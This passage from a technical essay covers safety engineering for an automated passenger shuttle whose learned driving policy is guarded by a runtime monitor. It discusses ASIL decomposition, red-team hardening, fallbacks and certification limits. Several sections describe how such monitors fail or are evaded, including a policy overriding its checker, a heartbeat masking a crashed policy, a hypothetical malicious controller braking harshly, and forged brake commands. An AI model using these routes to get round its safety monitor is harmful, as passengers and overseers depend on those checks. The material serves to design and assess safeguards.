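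| Detection of hardware faults | Attacks on working hardware | Self-tests, duplicated calculation and failure-rate analysis |
| Guaranteed timing | The longest delay measured so far | A calculated worst case, and braking whenever an answer is late |
| Independence from the policy | A shared lidar, computer and power supply | Separate parts, or proof that no shared part can disable both |
| Trustworthy fallback | Braking that worked in the tests | A fallback developed to the same ASIL as the monitor |
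| Control of changes | Reruns of old cases | Analysis of what each change affects, and new verification of those parts |
| Independent assessment | A red team's report | An assessor who does not answer to the developers |

### Hazards that no attacker tried

Every rule added during hardening responds to a particular attack. When the assessor sorts the rules by hazard, she finds six against hitting objects in the lane and none against rolling backwards while passengers board on a slope, because no tester happened to try a stop on a slope. Engineers who applied the guideword "when not requested" to brake release would have found this hazard before anyone built the shuttle.

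Rerunning the old cases will not reveal it. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) call this the pesticide paradox in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*. When engineers debug a system until it passes its tests, they remove only the bugs that those tests can find.

They also warn that repairs may barely improve safety if rare failures have a heavy tail, meaning that very many situations each cause a small share of the failures. Suppose 10,000 situations can defeat the monitor and each occurs once in 10 million hours. Together they cause a failure every 1,000 hours. Finding and repairing 50 of them would lower the failure rate by only 0.5%. If ten common situations caused nearly all the failures, the same work could remove most of the risk.

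To close the gap, the engineers need to start with the hazards and add successful attacks to the analysis. One hazard is that the shuttle moves while a passenger is caught in the door, and the trapped strap is one cause of it. The engineers would also test the new door seal with a coat hem and a dog lead, although no attacker has used either.

### Evidence for rules and for classifiers

The two-frame rule for dark objects takes perhaps a dozen lines of code. Engineers can specify what it should do, have a colleague review it, and test every condition. If they wrote the monitor's rules in a hurry, they can rewrite them all to ASIL D at modest cost.

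This approach doesn't work for a learned classifier, whose behaviour depends on parameters that code coverage does not measure. Suppose a tiny classifier uses the height $h$ and width $w$ of an object, in metres, and reports a person when

$$2h - 3w - 1 > 0$$

An adult 1.75 metres tall and 0.5 metres wide scores 1, and a bin 1 metre tall and 0.6 metres wide scores −0.8. These two tests exercise every line, every branch and the only condition, so coverage is complete. But a child 1 metre tall and 0.4 metres wide scores −0.2, and the classifier misses her. If training had produced a 2 instead of the 3, the classifier would have detected her and still rejected the bin, with the same code and the same coverage.

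A reviewer might notice the problem in a formula with three numbers, but not in a network with millions. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that occur without a malfunction, does not fill this gap. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that it lacks the specific software development requirements in Part 6 of ISO 26262. The engineers can collect evidence about the training data under ISO/PAS 8800, or design the monitor so that nothing rated ASIL D depends on the classifier.

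### Faults and delays in the monitor itself

Testers normally attack a monitor whose hardware works, so their tests can miss a selector switch that sticks in the position that lets the policy's commands through. This latent fault has no effect until the monitor rejects a command. If the switch sticks at a rate of 50 FIT (50 failures per billion hours) and mechanics test it once a year, after 4,000 hours of operation, the fault goes unnoticed for 2,000 hours on average. The chance that the switch is stuck when the monitor rejects a command is then 50 × 10⁻⁹ × 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. If the shuttle tests the switch at every stop, five minutes apart, the chance falls to about 2 in a billion.

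The monitor's processor can also miscalculate. Engineers often run the same instructions on two processor cores and compare the results. The comparison detects a flipped bit in one core but not a mistake in the program, which both cores would repeat.

The engineers need an upper limit on running time that holds in every cycle. If the stopping-distance check processes at most 50,000 lidar points and spends at most 0.2 microseconds on each, it takes no more than 10 milliseconds. This limit is harder to establish for a neural network. Nesti and colleagues explain that developers of machine-learning software and graphics processors optimise the average response time, not the worst case, and that delays vary even more when several networks share a processor. The selector can treat a late answer as a rejection, but if one answer in 1,000 is late, the shuttle will brake needlessly 36 times an hour.

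Or proposes a measure, the "pre-commit intervention rate", that counts only interventions made in time. Suppose the policy issues 100 unsafe commands and the monitor rejects 95 of them, but 15 of these rejections come after the command has taken effect. Counting all rejections gives 95%, while Or's measure gives 80%. Engineers can measure this rate in the attacks they already run if they record when each decision was due.

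### Freedom from interference

The policy and the monitor can fail together in two ways. In a cascading failure, a fault in one makes the other fail. In a common cause failure, a single event, such as the loss of a shared power supply, disables both. Freedom from interference means that no cascading failure can violate a safety requirement. Independence also rules out common cause failures.

ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry's association, describes how programs can interfere with each other through memory, timing and communication. In the shuttle, the policy's software could overwrite the monitor's speed limit, occupy the processor until the monitor misses its deadline, or pass on an old lidar frame as a new one.

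A monitor can protect its limits in memory by storing each one twice, the second time with every bit inverted. A speed limit of 9 metres per second is 00001001 in binary, and its inverse is 11110110. If a stray write turns the 9 into 25, which is 00011001, the two copies are no longer inverses and the monitor can switch to the fallback. At ASIL C and D, according to ZVEI, developers typically need a memory protection unit, a circuit that blocks stray writes. They also have to develop the protection to the highest ASIL on the computer.

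The hypervisor in Nesti and colleagues' rover provides much of this separation, and also divides the processor's cache and reserves memory bandwidth. But the policy, the monitor and the fallback all run on one chip, so a failure of that chip or its power supply would stop all three. The researchers reject separate computers for machines with tight limits on size, weight and power. That may be right for a small drone, but a passenger shuttle has room for a second computer with its own battery.

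### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

With enough independence, engineers can avoid having to develop the policy to ASIL D. They use a method called ASIL decomposition, which ISO (2018) covers in Part 9 of the standard. They assign the same safety requirement to two redundant elements and develop at least one of them to a lower level. An ASIL D requirement can be split in three ways:

- D and QM
- C and A
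- B and B

If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, the two parts always add up to the original level. The split changes how rigorously engineers must develop each element but does not relax the targets for random hardware failures.

Each element must be able to fulfil the original requirement by itself, and the two must be sufficiently independent. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that both keep the original level if they are not independent enough. If the shuttle's neural network shares a power supply with the monitor, the entire network could therefore have to meet ASIL D, which nobody knows how to do.

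The attractive option for an AI controller is to assign ASIL D to the monitor and QM to the policy. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), developers first search for every common-cause and cascading failure between the learned component and its monitor, and remove the causes. They can then treat the learned component as not safety-related, while the monitor takes on the component's original ASIL.

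This works well for a speed limit. Suppose the shuttle normally travels at 8 metres per second and must never exceed 9. The monitor has its own wheel-speed sensors, processor and battery, and it can cut the motor and apply the brakes. The shuttle accelerates at no more than 2 metres per second squared, even on the steepest part of the route, and the intervention takes effect 0.3 seconds after the measurement. The speed can rise by up to 0.6 metres per second in that time, so the monitor intervenes at 8.4. Engineers can check the sensors against a calibrated instrument and read the whole rule. The limit still holds if the policy is retrained.

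The split is easiest to plan before the hardware exists. *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* (2019) recommends making the split as early as possible, preferably when engineers first assign safety functions to parts of the vehicle. TTTech Auto's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* warns that adding fault boundaries to a finished design leads to "architectural band-aids" with dangerous side effects. TTTech Auto sells safety technology to carmakers, so it has an interest in early orders, but the shuttle's shared lidar and power supply are examples of the problem.

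### When the monitor must recognise a pedestrian

If the requirement is to brake for a person, the same split means the monitor has to detect the person to ASIL D without the policy's help. *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* (2018), a post by the University of York, calls perception the "safety bottleneck" of automated driving. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road, partly because its software had not reliably identified her. A monitor that relied on the same identification would have had the same wrong information.

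If the shuttle's monitor uses the policy's list of detected people, it misses anyone the policy fails to detect. The two are then no longer independent, and the policy's perception has to meet ASIL D. If the engineers give the monitor its own classifier instead, they need ASIL D evidence for that classifier and have to show that it doesn't tend to miss the same people as the policy.

They could try to split the detection into two parts at ASIL B. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar within a single neural network. Separate branches process the camera image, the lidar data and other inputs, and the network combines their results. If one sensor fails, the others should still supply enough information to drive with reduced performance.

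The proposal is a concept without experiments, and Kirchner and colleagues leave verifying independence to future work. Their implementation shows why this will be difficult. It projects the lidar points onto the camera image and feeds the combined data into one network, so an error in the calibration between the two sensors, or a fault in that network, would affect both sources. Even with separate branches, the part that combines them would remain a single point of failure.

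The monitor could instead brake for any solid object in the lane, which requires only distances and no recognition of people. But a person on the kerb is not yet in the lane. To stop for someone who steps out 5 metres ahead, the shuttle must travel no faster than about 4.6 metres per second (17 km/h), with the same latency, braking and margin as before. Since the monitor cannot tell a person from a lamp post, the shuttle would have to slow down for lamp posts too.

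The engineers can also require the policy to show that the lane is clear by submitting, with each command, lidar points that lie on the road surface at close intervals along the next 12 metres. The monitor would check the points' positions, and a code from the lidar would prove that they came from the sensor. A black bin hides the road behind it, so the policy could not supply those points and the shuttle would brake, however little light the bin reflects. The monitor would still miss a thin chain, because it hides almost none of the road. A wet road returns fewer laser pulses, so this monitor would stop the shuttle more often in the rain.

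This check is simple enough for ASIL D, but it shows only that the road is empty now. The policy must still predict whether the woman on the kerb is about to cross, unless the shuttle always drives slowly enough to stop for her.

### The doer and the checker

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon, calls the combination of a QM policy and a high-integrity monitor a doer/checker design. The doer drives, and the checker blocks its unsafe commands. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Kane, Black and Koopman, 2019) describes how developers undermine this design, often while trying to reduce false alarms.

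A simple checker has to be cautious. It may, for example, keep the shuttle out of an alley only slightly wider than the shuttle. The developers may then let the policy override the checker by reporting that the alley is safe. But a faulty policy can send the same report, so the policy becomes safety-related and must meet the checker's ASIL. The alternatives are to accept the detour or build a more complex checker, which means developing more software to ASIL D.

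Developers make a similar mistake when the checker waits for signs that the doer has failed. Many programs send a regular "heartbeat" signal to show that they are running, but a timer can keep sending this signal after most of the driving software has crashed. A policy can also pass a self-test and still drive dangerously.

Kane and colleagues suggest a thought experiment in which engineers assume that the doer knows every detail of the design and is trying to cause as much harm as it can. If the doer could succeed, it is safety-related. This exercise puts the attacker inside the policy, whereas red teams usually attack through scenes, messages and instructions.

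The shuttle's hardened monitor fails the test because it lets every brake command through. A malicious policy could not drive into the black bin, but it could accelerate and brake at full force until the standing passengers fell over, which would violate the ASIL B safety goal against sudden stops. The engineers could limit the policy's braking to 2 metres per second squared unless the monitor has also detected an obstacle. But with that limit, if the policy detected a person whom the monitor had missed, the shuttle would need 16 metres to stop instead of 8.

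### A fallback that keeps working

The checker also needs an equally reliable fallback. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* notes that the standard tacitly assumes a vehicle is safe once a faulty function has switched off.

On most of its route, the shuttle can come close to meeting the assumption if springs apply the brakes whenever the power fails. The tram crossing is an exception. Suppose the tracks and the space a tram needs are 4 metres wide, the shuttle is 5 metres long, and the power fails just as its front reaches the tracks. At 8 metres per second, the shuttle takes 8 metres to stop, which leaves its last metre in the tram's path. The fallback should instead hold the speed for 1.1 seconds and brake on the far side. To do that, it needs the motor, the steering and an estimate of the shuttle's position, so these also become part of the ASIL D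 function and need a second power supply.

### Changes and assessment

A repair can introduce a new fault (Koopman and colleagues call this fault reinjection), so the count of clean runs restarts with every version. With 3,000 clean runs per version, ten hardening cycles take 30,000 runs, but only the last 3,000 are evidence for the current version.

The engineers can reduce this work by analysing what a change affects. If the door rule and the lidar threshold share no data, a change to the door rule requires new door tests and a test of the complete monitor, but the analysis of the threshold still holds. Retraining a neural network can alter all its parameters, so engineers cannot confine the effects in this way. They would also have to show that they had found the cause of the failure, which Koopman and colleagues consider especially difficult when the repair involves retraining.

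Changing a single number can be as serious as changing the code. The lower threshold for dark objects caused many needless stops, even though the monitor's program had not changed. An Airbus A400M military transport crashed because of corrupted calibration parameters in its software. The shuttle's limits and thresholds therefore need the same reviews and version control as its program.

The lack of independent assessment is in principle the easiest gap to close, because the operator can hire an assessor. But ZVEI reports that the car industry has no qualification scheme for assessors and relies on their experience and reputation. A red team cannot replace the assessor, because it reports only on the attacks it tried. ZVEI advises bringing the assessor in early, while a shared power supply can still be changed cheaply.

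### What a certified controller can miss

Closing all these gaps would not guarantee that the shuttle is safe. ZVEI regards full compliance with ISO 26262 as the minimum for functional safety, but not as generally enough to make a product safe. One reason is that a requirement may itself be wrong.

Koopman (2025), in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, criticises a standard definition of the safety case, which refers to safety "in a given operating environment". Real environments change, and nobody can define them completely. One of his examples is a crash into an articulated bus. If a specification treated every vehicle as a rigid box, a controller that met the specification could still misjudge where the rear of a bending bus will be.

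Here the hardening loop has an advantage over a document review, as the trapped strap showed. Such attacks are most useful before the engineers settle the requirements, when a discovery does not yet force them to repeat an assessment.

### Hostile inputs

An assessor working to ISO 26262 checks whether a fault could stop the shuttle from braking, but not whether somebody could forge the brake command. In a well-known example of this threat, a remote attack on an unaltered 2014 Jeep Cherokee gave the attackers control of critical functions (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI*).

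ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, covers such attacks. Engineers list what an attacker could damage, describe how an attacker could get in, and rate each attack by impact and feasibility. Feasibility can depend on the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment that an attack requires. A forged brake command through the shuttle's diagnostic port needs someone on board with a laptop. The same command through the mobile network could reach 1,000 shuttles at once, so engineers would probably give it priority. They must also keep watching for new weaknesses after the shuttle goes into service.

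Results from the hardening loop are useful here, because a successful attack is direct evidence of feasibility.

Security measures can conflict with the timing guarantees that functional safety requires. Ranjbar and colleagues warn that strong encryption can overload a vehicle's small processors and make urgent messages late. They describe SEDAN, a system that chooses encryption key lengths and schedules messages so that safety-critical ones still meet their deadlines. In tests with data from a Chevrolet Camaro, it met all of these deadlines. The shuttle's engineers would have to include the time for checking each message's code in their 0.3 seconds of latency.

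### Evidence from the whole system

Some developers put more weight on the record of the complete vehicle than on certificates for its parts. Waymo, for example, bases much of its public case for safety on its cars' crash rates. A good argument for this is that a collision counts whether it comes from a broken sensor, a wrong specification or two certified components that work badly together, and nobody has to foresee the cause.

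A supplier's record is harder to transfer to a new vehicle. Koopman and colleagues describe a hypothetical emergency brake that works poorly in tight curves. Human drivers slow down for such curves, so the weakness never appears in the accident data. An automated car that takes the curves faster would encounter it. If the shuttle's operator bought this brake because of its excellent record in ordinary cars, that record would be evidence of how the brake performs with drivers who slow down for tight curves.

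A fleet's own record avoids this problem, but the failures in it may not be independent. All the vehicles run the same software, and many may meet the same unusual situation at once, such as people in costumes at Halloween. Koopman and colleagues point out that a company may then have no time to fix a fault after the first accident before others follow. Safe driving during the rest of the year would provide little evidence about how the vehicles would handle Halloween.

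The record also comes too late to justify the first passenger journeys, so the shuttle's operator has to rely on analysis, tests and component evidence for those. Once the shuttle is in service, engineers can use the record to check the assumptions behind that evidence. For instance, if the monitor rejects a command every day instead of the expected once a year, the engineers have underestimated how often the policy fails, even if nobody has been hurt.

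### How researchers limit their claims

Researchers who build or study such checks often claim less than a product brochure would. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, present a method for evaluating the advice that language models give to operators of industrial plants. The team comes from the company Refiant and Imperial College London. A recommendation has to pass five tests: its record is complete, its evidence is valid, it addresses the hazard, it stays within the model's authority and the plant's procedures, and its predicted physical effects are acceptable. Only then does it receive a score:

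$$A = 0.15s_1 + 0.15s_2 + 0.20s_3 + 0.30s_4 + 0.20s_5$$

The terms $s_1$ to $s_4$ rate the quality of the evidence, the understanding of the hazard, the admissibility of the action and its physical effects, each from 0 to 1. The last term, $s_5$, rates usefulness. Under the formula alone, a recommendation that was perfect except for exceeding the model's authority could still score 0.8. Because the tests come before the formula, that recommendation gets no score. Safety engineers apply the same principle when they don't let a smooth ride offset a failure to detect a pedestrian.

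Misra and colleagues state that none of their results amounts to functional-safety certification or permission to deploy an autonomous controller. Their method evaluates recorded advice and does not guard a plant while it runs. It includes only two plant profiles, a chemical reactor and a distillation column, both written within the same project. It has no separate set of unseen or adversarial cases. A wrong limit in a profile would produce a wrong verdict every time, however reliably the program applied it.

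A May 2026 review by Or, founder and chief executive of STATE16, sets similar limits. He writes that a runtime guardrail should not replace certified control, verified hardware limits or operator training, and that it cannot guarantee safety if the sensors reveal too little, the constraints are incomplete or the surroundings are adversarial. He adds that even a safe stop is valid only under certain conditions. The shuttle's engineers would have to write those conditions down for every metre of the route, including the tram crossing.
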